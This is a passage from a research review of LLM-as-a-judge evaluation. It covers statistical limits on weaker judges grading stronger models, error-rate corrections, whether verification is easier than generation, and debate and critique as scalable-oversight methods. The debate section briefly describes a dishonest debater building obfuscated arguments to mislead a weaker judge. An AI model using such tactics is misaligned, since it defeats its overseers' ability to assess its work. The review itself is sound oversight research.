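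For example, suppose the judge and student are equally accurate: the student is right on 90 of 100 outputs, and the judge's verdict is correct on 90. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 10 of the student's bad outputs and wrongly rejects 10 good ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Researchers can't tell from the number of rejections alone how many are genuine failures, so they have to estimate that from the trusted sample. In this case, 500 trusted labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 900 trusted labels would alone. That figure approaches 1,000 only as both the judge and the student approach perfect accuracy.

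Most cases are less favourable. When the 90% judge grades the 95% student, 500 labels count as about 670 if errors are independent but only 501 if they are nested, so in the nested case the judge adds almost nothing. Dorner and colleagues show that with nested errors, labels for a student more accurate than the judge never count for more than 1.125 times their number.

The theorem assumes that each verdict is pass or fail and that the trusted labels come from a random sample of the outputs. It also assumes that the correction is right on average and treats the judge as a black box, which rules out methods that use a question's content to predict where the judge will go wrong. The condition about accuracy compares the judge's ability to grade with the student's ability to do the task. Dorner and colleagues intend it for tasks where grading is about as difficult as doing the task. If grading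 is much easier, a judge that is worse than the student at the task may still agree with the ground truth more often than the student is right, and the limit of two no longer applies.

The limit rises gradually as the judge makes fewer mistakes relative to the student. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the student, where ε is at most 1, the labels count for at most 2/ε times their number. With a student at 90%, a judge at 95% makes half as many mistakes, so 500 labels could count as up to 2,000. A judge at 98% makes a fifth as many, which raises the limit to 5,000. A five-point lead raises the limit less when both judge and student are less accurate. If the judge is at 65% and the student at 60%, the judge makes seven-eighths as many mistakes, and 500 labels count as at most about 1,140.

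These are upper limits, and the gains that Dorner and colleagues measured were usually lower:

- On MMLU, they stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. GPT-4 fell short of two even as a judge of Llama 3 70B, which is less accurate than GPT-4.
- On *MT-Bench*, where GPT-4's choices stood in for those of human experts, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.
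- On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model in the test judged the weakest.

Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability for each answer on MMLU, the factor rose for every student. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved the limit only for prediction-powered inference, so a better method might exist.

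Splitting the test by subject made little difference to this pattern. With GPT-4 judging two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects, even though a judge that is weaker than a student overall could be stronger in some subjects, where fewer labels might then be needed. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the factor exceeded two in 6 subjects.

Doubling the value of 500 expert verdicts is still useful if each one is expensive. But researchers still need some trusted verdicts on the student's own outputs, and they need many to measure PGR precisely. In the earlier example, 500 trusted labels for each of the three models, on separate questions, would measure the true PGR of 60% only to within about 15 points either way. If no trusted source can grade the student's work, researchers can't use this method because they have no trusted labels to start from.

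### Estimating the judge's error rates

Another approach is to describe the judge by two error rates and work backwards from its score. This approach comes from medicine, where researchers have long had to evaluate diagnostic tests against imperfect reference standards. If a new test detects a disease that the standard test missed, anyone who trusts the standard will count the detection as a false alarm. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) explicitly draws the parallel with language-model judges.

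Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of correct outputs that it passes, and its specificity, *q*₀, is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. A student with a true accuracy of θ then receives an average score of

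$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for θ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the independent example, both rates are 0.9. A score of 0.86 gives (0.86 − 0.1)/0.8, which is the correct 0.95.

When the two rates differ, the direction of the error depends on how good the student is. Lee and colleagues give an example of a judge that passes 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. It overrates students whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above, so good and bad students look more alike than they are. Researchers estimate the two rates from a calibration set, which contains outputs with both human and machine verdicts. With this judge and a raw score of 30%, narrowing the confidence interval to 10 points takes about 200 calibration examples.

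The method allows the calibration set to have a different proportion of correct outputs from the test set, but it assumes that the judge's pass rates for correct and incorrect outputs are each the same in both sets. Researchers could calibrate a judge on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them, but if the judge misses more errors in difficult work, the rates measured on easier problems will be wrong for harder ones. Lee and colleagues also define the truth as what human evaluators would decide, so their method was never meant for outputs that people cannot assess.

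Even with human labels, the gains from correction are uncertain. In a poster on the same work, Lee and colleagues describe how accurate a judge must be for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the human labels alone. They report that no judge they evaluated on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies, was accurate enough yet, though the stronger judges came closer.

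### When error rates differ between students

The correction can mislead when researchers calibrate it on one student and apply it to another. In the nested example, the judge passes all of the 80% student's correct answers and rejects half of the wrong ones, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.5. With these rates, the formula changes the perfect student's score from 90% to 80% and the 95% student's score to 90%, while the 90% student gets 100%. The ranking above the judge's level is still reversed, and the differences between students are twice as large.

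The judge actually passes about 95% of the 95% student's correct answers. It also passes all of the wrong ones, because it makes the same mistakes as the student, so its specificity is 0. Although the judge is right on 90% of questions, it is slightly worse than chance at telling this student's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied how much such differences distort results. The correction formula divides by Youden's *J*, which is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and a small *J* magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Fiedler simulated a comparison between two models that were 5 points apart, with a *J* of 0.3 for the first model. Once *J* for the second model reached 0.6, applying the same correction to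 both models made the comparison more biased than using the raw scores.

Real judges can differ by this much. Fiedler had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B grade two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

| Subject | Judge | *J* on Gemma 3 12B's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
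| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In biology, both judges were far less informative about Gemma 3's answers than about Qwen's, and Mistral Large's *J* for Gemma 3 was not clearly above zero. A comparison with shared calibration then put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence.

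Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for every model being compared, and treating the results with caution if *J* is low or varies. This requires trusted labels for each model, which removes much of the saving in labels that made shared calibration attractive. Separate calibration removes the systematic error but can leave a very imprecise estimate. Epidemiologists had found the same weakness in the original formula, which can produce larger errors on average than no correction.

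### What prior knowledge of the judge is worth

All these methods spend trusted labels on learning how the judge errs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a calculation of how much better researchers could do if they already had this information. With exact error rates, the trusted labels count for

$$1 + \frac{N}{n}\rho^2$$

times their number, where *N* is again the number of outputs that only the judge has graded. This has no upper limit. For the 95% student with independent errors, 500 labels and 10,000 further verdicts from the judge would be worth about 3,000 labels, compared with at most 670 when the error rates are unknown. So the limit of two does not come from the judge's mistakes as such. Researchers could average out any amount of random error if they had exact figures for how often the judge makes each kind of mistake on this student's work.

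In practice, the trusted labels can only narrow the range of plausible error rates for the judge. The method in the paper uses them to set bounds on those rates, then looks for the student accuracy and the error rates within the bounds that best explain all the data. This makes the estimate less erratic when labels are scarce, but introduces some bias if the true rates lie outside the bounds. The theorem by Dorner and colleagues covers only unbiased methods, so it does not strictly apply here.

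The measured improvement is still modest. On data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% relative to the other corrections, roughly as much as 10% more labels would. A version that estimates separate error rates for outputs on which the judge is more or less confident reduced it by about 30% when labels were scarcest. The advantage shrinks with more labels because they reduce the random error of the competing methods but not the bias from wrong bounds.

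The paper shows that for a very able student, who rarely fails, the bias comes mainly from misestimating how often the judge rejects good outputs. If a student fails on 2% of tasks and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good work, most of the rejections are false. A small error in estimating that 5% can then be as large as the student's whole failure rate.

### Ranking without any trusted labels

The judge ceiling argument assumes that there are no trusted labels. Vossler and colleagues asked what can be learned from a judge's scores without them, even with unlimited data. For pass-or-fail grading, they found that a student with a higher pass rate really is better if the judge has the same error rates for every student and is more likely to pass correct work than incorrect work. The true accuracies remain unknown, but the ranking is right. This is why the judge in the independent example could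 rank students above its own level. The judge in the nested example has different error rates for different students, so the result does not apply to it.

The result changes if the judge uses three or more grades, as judges of essays and research plans commonly do. Suppose a judge grades plans as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3). It grades 40% of student A's plans poor, 30% fair and 30% good, and it grades half of student B's plans poor and half good. A averages 1.9 and B averages 2.0, so B is better if all these grades are correct.

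Now suppose that the judge always grades good and poor plans correctly but marks half of all fair plans as poor. Then for every plan of A's graded fair, another fair plan was graded poor. A actually wrote 10% poor plans, 60% fair and 30% good, for an average of 2.2. B wrote no fair plans, so its average is still 2.0, and A is better. The judge treats both students alike in each case, and the two cases produce the same grades. More data would not help to decide between the cases, because both fit the grades perfectly.

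Vossler and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general when there are three or more grades. More judges do not remove it, although very large differences between students can still be clear. Researchers need some outside belief about the judge, such as how harshly it grades middling work. Vossler and colleagues recommend stating such beliefs as probabilities and checking whether changing them changes the ranking.

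They tried this on 19 models' solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, which the judges marked as correct, partly correct or incorrect. When the analysis assumed that each judge had the same error rates for every model except itself, the 95% intervals for a model's rank contained the true rank only 56% of the time. Allowing these rates to vary a little raised the figure to 72%, and allowing much more variation raised it to 90%, but the wider intervals ruled out fewer rankings. The "true" ranks also came from language-model judges, but these had reference solutions to compare against.

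## Whether a judge can assess an answer it could not have produced

A person can check a completed sudoku in about a minute by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9. Solving it may take an hour, and someone who gave up on it can still check a friend's solution. If all tasks were like this, a judge could grade students far more able than itself, and the first premise of the judge ceiling argument would be false.

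For some tasks, checking an answer can be nearly as hard as producing it. Suppose a computer proposes a round trip for a driver with 20 stops to make. A checker can easily confirm that the route visits every stop, and add up its length. But confirming that no shorter route exists means ruling out about 60 quadrillion others, which takes much the same mathematics as finding the shortest route. A long plan, such as a ten-year research programme, is harder still to judge. Its quality can't be calculated the way a route's length can, so the judge has to predict where each step will lead, and then compare the result with plans that nobody has written down.

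Researchers disagree about whether checking an answer is usually easier than producing one. In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that checking is much easier in practically every area of research and development. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubted that people could verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagreed in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He traced the intuition that checking is easier to a class of problems called NP, which by definition includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

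Wentworth's example refutes the universal claim, but a judge in an experiment only has to assess the programs the student writes, and researchers can tell the student to write ones that are easy to check. The judge must then reject any program it cannot follow, including some that do stop, so the student gets no credit for work that is beyond the judge. Christiano's appeal to experience also has a weakness, because a gold judge grading a student above its own level lacks two advantages that reviewers have in most fields. Those reviewers are about as able as the authors, and experiments, customers and rivals expose many of the mistakes they miss.

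### Grading questions that the judge got wrong

Language models allow a direct test, because researchers can have a model answer a question and then grade other models' answers to it. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues did this in *No Free Labels* (2025), using questions that require professional knowledge. Finance professionals wrote 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions, each with a full solution. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts. The solution spreads three payments totalling $21,000 evenly over the two years, calculates nine months' worth as $7,875, and records the $4,875 of this that remains unpaid.

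The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from *MT-Bench* to these, after correcting the reference answers. Six language models each answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Human experts graded each response three times with the correct solution in front of them, and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

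Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge received one correct and one incorrect response to a question and had to pick the correct one. It judged each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie.

Krumdick and colleagues report agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them gives each verdict, then

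$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two graders who each pass 80% of answers would agree 68% of the time by chance, so if they agree 84% of the time, their kappa is only 0.5.

The table splits each judge's pairwise kappa by whether that judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
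|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
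| Yi 1.5 34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own answer as the reference, its kappa with the experts was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on questions it had failed. If there were no ties and each position held the correct response half the time, these values would correspond to 93% and 58% agreement, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement on the failed questions was low partly because the reference was wrong on all of them. But even without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa on these questions was only 0.30.

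An expert's solution raised this to 0.83. So GPT-4o could read the responses well enough but had mostly lacked the right answer. References written by a model also helped. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges GPT-4o's answers as references, after experts had confirmed them. Across the five judges, the average kappa was 0.61 with these references, 0.69 with human ones and 0.46 with none. It fell to 0.21 with references that the researchers had altered to be wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller and weaker judge, graded better with expert solutions than GPT-4o did without them.

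These results support the first premise in a weakened form. Without a reference, Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.39 on questions it had failed, well above chance, so it could sometimes recognize a correct answer that it had not produced. A judge that only compared each response with its own wrong answer could not have done this. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.30 corresponds to about 65% agreement. If a better student corrects 100 wrong answers on questions GPT-4o had failed, GPT-4o would prefer the new answer about 65 times and the old one about 35 times. The student would still gain 30 points, compared with 78 on questions that GPT-4o can answer. With Phi-4 as the judge, the student would gain nothing.

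The comparison has some limits. Questions that a model fails tend to be harder, and wrong answers to them may be harder to spot for reasons unrelated to the judge's own failure. Each model answered each question only once, with some randomness, so it might have solved some of its "failed" questions on another attempt. The paper was revised in April 2026, but all five judges date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model. Krumdick and colleagues kept them because adding a model requires another round of expert grading. Today's best models would probably answer more of these questions correctly, and it is unclear whether their judgment would worsen as sharply on the questions they still failed.

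### How closely judging follows solving

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Do Before You Judge*. They tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, including multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and school arithmetic. Three relatively weak models supplied the answers, and the judges marked each answer correct or incorrect.

They too found a large gap at first. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B's verdicts had an F1 score of 89% on questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the others. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's passes that were deserved and the share of correct answers that it passed. But the difficulty of the questions and the judges' leniency could explain most of this gap. When the judge gets a question wrong, the weaker models usually do too, so most of the answers to it are wrong. The judges also passed between 11 and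 22 percentage points more MMLU-Pro answers than were correct. A lenient judge scores well on easy questions, where most answers deserve to pass, and badly on hard ones.

To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, let *G* be 1 if the judge answered it correctly, *J* be 1 if the judge's verdict was right, and *A* be 1 if the answer under review was correct. Then

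$$r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

measures how closely good verdicts go with good answers once the correctness of the answer under review is held fixed. Across 11 judges and three representative datasets, 25 of the 33 correlations were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. Lin and colleagues concluded that a model's ability to judge is largely independent of its ability to solve.

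That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because a weak correlation can go with a large difference in accuracy. In *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly. When it judged without a reference, its verdicts were right on roughly 89% of pairs for those questions and 65% of pairs for the rest. Despite this serious loss of reliability, the correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly is only about 0.29, which would count as weak by the standards of Lin and colleagues. (The correlation needs no adjustment for *A*, since every pair contains one correct and one incorrect response.)

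In both studies, the correlation is higher when the judge uses its own answer as a reference. Lin and colleagues found that it rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values then exceeded 0.5. The same rough calculation for GPT-4o gives a rise from 0.29 to 0.42. Using its own answer makes a judge's verdict more accurate when that answer is right, but can make it less accurate when the answer is wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the technique improved verdicts only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets. The technique is therefore riskiest when a judge grades students above its own level, because the questions that separate those students are mostly ones the judge would get wrong.

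Comparisons between models show a much closer link between answering well and judging well than comparisons between questions do. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by how well they answered open-ended requests, and again by how well they judged other models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.84 on the AlpacaEval benchmark and 0.97 on Arena-Hard, which has more technical questions. Both figures exclude the pairs of answers on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Those were more than half of all pairs, and the correlations were much lower when they were included.

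The ability to answer and the ability to judge can be strongly correlated across models but only weakly across questions. A generally able model will answer more questions correctly and give better verdicts, even if some of its bad verdicts fall on questions it would have answered correctly. However, GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings. A model that shared GPT-4o's preferences would have ranked higher as a writer and as a judge, so the correlation may partly measure resemblance to GPT-4o.

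These studies suggest that models that are better at a task are usually better judges of it, and that a model's verdicts are less reliable on questions it cannot answer, though often still better than chance. They do not show what happens when a student is better than the judge on every kind of question. Lin and colleagues deliberately had strong models judge weaker ones, and GPT-4o was the best of the six models on the finance questions.

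### Judging answers from newer models

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation. Developers often train small models as judges, using examples of good and bad answers. The models these judges grade keep improving, so a judge may have to assess better answers than the ones it learned from. Singh and colleagues simulated this by dividing models into a weaker, mostly older group and a stronger, mostly newer one. On a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weaker models solved 17% to 26% and the stronger ones 42% to 50%.

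The judges learned from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, so they could not succeed just by recognizing which model wrote better. Three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters served as judges, and each was trained with three methods. In all nine cases, judges trained on the weaker group's answers did worse on the stronger group's.

This could be a judge ceiling, or the judges could have been unfamiliar with the newer answers. To find out, Singh and colleagues trained the same models again on answers from the stronger group. Every judge improved at grading that group. The largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for the 24-billion-parameter judge trained with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of good and bad verdicts. Plain fine-tuning on good verdicts produced only small gains. The retrained judges graded the weaker group about as well as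 the old ones did, and sometimes better.

Unfamiliarity therefore caused at least part of the decline. Another result supports this explanation. Nearly all the retrained judges did worse on the weaker group's answers than on the stronger group's, although the weaker models' answers should not have been too difficult for them. This drop was generally smaller than the one in the other direction, so the difficulty of the stronger models' answers may also have contributed.

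Two of the three judges were trained from 8-billion-parameter models in the weaker group. They improved at judging models that solved about twice as many problems as they did, so a judge's ability to solve problems does not by itself determine how well it can grade answers. But the training used known answers to identify the correct response in each pair, and open-ended work has no such answers. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training, even when the answers came from the same group of models. Training on problems with answer keys might therefore help less on new problems that have no answer key.

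### Why two opponents might help a weaker judge

A judge could also get help from other models while grading. The best-known proposal is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally able models argue for opposite answers, each trying to convince a less able judge.

A chess-like game shows why this might work. Suppose one debater claims White can force a win within 60 moves, counting both players' moves. With 30 options at each turn, there are more than 10⁸⁸ possible continuations, far too many for a judge to examine. But the judge can have the debater play White against the opponent. If the claim is true, White has a good reply to everything Black tries, so a perfect player will win; otherwise, a perfect opponent will find a defence. The judge only has to know the rules and watch one game of at most 60 moves.

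An argument can work the same way. One debater makes a claim and gives reasons for it, the opponent picks the reason it considers weakest, and the first debater defends that reason with further reasons. After enough rounds, the disagreement narrows to a point small enough for the judge to decide directly, such as a single line of arithmetic.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, makes this precise. It can model the judge as a computer limited to calculations whose length grows as a fixed power of the size of the question. If one model supplies evidence, this judge can confirm a solution to any problem in NP, the class to which Wentworth objected, by checking the evidence as one would check a completed sudoku. If two models debate and both play perfectly, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate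 amount of memory, even if that took an extremely long time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The disagreement has to break down into steps, and the judge has to decide the last one correctly. This is plausible for a calculation, but two debaters who disagree about whether a research plan is promising may never reach a point the judge can settle. Both debaters also have to play perfectly, and for some PSPACE problems this could take more computation than anyone will ever have. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a version of debate in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more.

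Another difficulty is the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater may be able to build a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate, even if the honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false. A 2025 paper by the same three researchers modifies the rules to reduce this risk. The judge's ceiling therefore remains, but the theorem shows that, under these assumptions, a judge can correctly assess answers far beyond what it could produce or check alone, provided that it never makes a mistake about the small question at the end.

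### Debate with weaker judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate has often helped in experiments where the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. In that case the debaters may only be passing on information. Earlier studies found smaller benefits or none when judges could see everything relevant, as a gold judge usually can.

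Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the problem and the proposed solution. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

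They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. A judge that passed everything would have a low F1 score for incorrect solutions. The table shows how many problems each model could solve on its own and how debate changed the judge's macro-F1 compared with consultancy.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by proposer | Solved by judge | Change with debate (points) |
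|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate produced clear gains in three pairings and no detectable change in the other two. One of those gains, for the largest Qwen model, fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions they passed fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

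The size of the ability gap did not determine whether debate worked. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and still benefited, while gpt-oss-20B was within 9 points of its proposer and did not. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's objections for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judges also became less careful. When gpt-oss-20B was given only the proposer's side, it worked through the solution independently in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarized the two sides' claims.

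The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the data cannot show which one matters more. The two kinds of task also differ greatly in difficulty, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from the effect of the models' general ability.

The study also found that models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems gave correct verdicts 76% to 91% of the time, which is some evidence that checking is easier than producing. But a judge that accepted every solution from a model with a 74% success rate would be right 74% of the time, so the advantage of checking is smaller than it looks.

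In the successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's objections came within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. The objections raised the ceiling to about the critic's level, which can rise with the student's ability because the critic was a copy of the student. But researchers could have obtained nearly the same scores by using the critic's verdicts directly. The judge's contribution would matter more if a critic tried to mislead it. Elasky and colleagues did not test this, since each debater argued for the position it had chosen.

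Almost all of the gains came from the critic's first message, and further rounds changed few verdicts. The complexity theory would suggest a different result, because in it the later rounds reduce a large disagreement to one the judge can settle. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of an independent critique than for the value of debate itself. Elasky and colleagues also cite a study by Engels and colleagues of four methods for overseeing stronger models. Debate did best at a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger model improved.

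Anyone using a critic to raise a gold judge's ceiling would first need to establish that the critic is more accurate than the judge on the kind of work being graded. Elasky and colleagues recommend doing this before relying on debate. They could do it themselves because test programs and hidden solutions showed which answers were correct. They suggest that debate might also expose hidden assumptions or inconsistencies in experimental designs or long plans, but they did not test it on such tasks.

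### A weaker model as critic

Critiques might also be useful when the critic is less able than the student. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a strong model write an answer, a weaker model comment on it, and the strong model revise it. The critic did not have to know the solution to point out that the reasoning looked incomplete or that the answer had missed a condition.

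The largest measured gap in ability was on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B solved 71.7% of them alone, and the critic, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 40%. With the critic's comments, Qwen3-8B solved 75%, a gain of two problems. A second pairing used Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and a critic with 3.8 billion. Phi-4's success rate rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

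Some of this gain may have come from the stronger model getting a second look at its answer, rather than from the critic's comments. Jin and colleagues did not report how well it would have revised without comments. They did test revisions based on deliberately bad critiques, choosing one that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one wherever such a critique existed. Even then, Phi-4 scored 68.3% on IFEval, up from its original 61.6%. Much of the gain on IFEval therefore probably came from revising at all. Bad critiques did more harm on the science questions. Given 16 attempts at each, Phi-4 solved 90.4% of the questions at least once with ordinary critiques, 83.3% with bad ones, and 83.8% with no critique.

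Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as they would after reading a helpful critique. On IFEval, Phi-4's average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

These figures all measure how good the student's answers became, not how well the weaker model could tell a good answer from a bad one, so they don't show that the judge's ceiling rose. If anything, a critic that improves the student without improving the judge brings the student closer to that ceiling. The training method also relied on correct answers from outside, because it kept a critique only if the revised answer was right, and the weaker model could not have decided that reliably by itself.

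## The circularity of treating the strongest model as ground truth

Where no answer key exists, researchers usually pick the strongest available model as the gold judge. This looks sensible, because models that are better at a task also tend to be better judges of it. But someone first has to establish which model is the strongest, and for open-ended work the evidence often comes from other model judges. The reasoning then runs in a circle:

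1. Researchers treat a model's verdicts as correct because it is the strongest model available.
2. They call it the strongest partly because it scores highest on benchmarks of open-ended work.
3. Models much like it, sometimes its own predecessors, assign the scores on those benchmarks.

Krumdick and colleagues name four model-judged benchmarks that people commonly use to evaluate frontier models: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench.

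When the top-ranked model becomes the next gold judge, the ranking can depend on which judge came first. Suppose there are two families of language models, one terse and one wordy, and each family's judges favour its own style. If the field starts with a terse judge, a terse model comes top, becomes the next gold judge and puts another terse model first. Starting with a wordy judge would keep wordy models on top in the same way. In both cases each new judge would agree with the last, so researchers couldn't tell from the scores that the result depended on where they started.

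In practice, treating the strongest model as ground truth is seldom completely circular, because the strongest models usually also lead on tests with answer keys and on programming tasks that a computer can check. This evidence doesn't depend on model judges, but most of it comes from tasks different from the gold judge's. For example, a high score in competition mathematics is only indirect evidence that a model can rank research plans.

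### Ordinary dependence on an instrument

A baker trusts a kitchen scale without measuring the flour another way. This is not circular, because someone has checked the scale with known weights, and the baker would throw it out if it showed 1.2 kilograms for a one-kilogram weight. Circularity does harm when no possible result could count against the instrument.

When a gold judge gives a student's research plan a low score, either the plan is poor or the judge has missed what is good about it. Researchers who define the judge's verdict as the truth will always conclude that the plan is poor. A student much more able than the judge could therefore lose marks for its best ideas, and the researchers would not count this as the judge's error.

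*Beyond the Surface* (2025) comes close to this circularity. It measures how much language models favour their own answers, and uses three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as "gold judges" of the answers' quality. In discussing its limitations, it suggests that more capable models could supply a more reliable gold standard. That is good advice if we have evidence other than model judges' verdicts of which models are more capable.

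Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, also preferred one model judge to another, but they had independent evidence for their choice. They compared GPT-5 mini with Omni-Judge, an older model for grading answers to the Omni-MATH olympiad problems. Both judges graded five models' answers to 4,181 problems against reference answers. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini changed the ranking and moved Gemini 3 Pro to first place. On the hardest problems, the two judges' scores for one model differed by 12 points.

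Two mathematicians then worked through 100 of the 338 cases in which the judges disagreed about GPT-5's answers. Excluding cases with a faulty problem or reference answer, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. The comparison could have favored Omni-Judge, so the result is a real reason to prefer GPT-5 mini. On difficult cases the mathematicians consulted a council of models that included GPT-5 itself, but for a disputed formula the result was a proof that other people can check. The comparison covers only disagreements, so it does not show how often both judges made the same mistake.

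### Human raters as the next link

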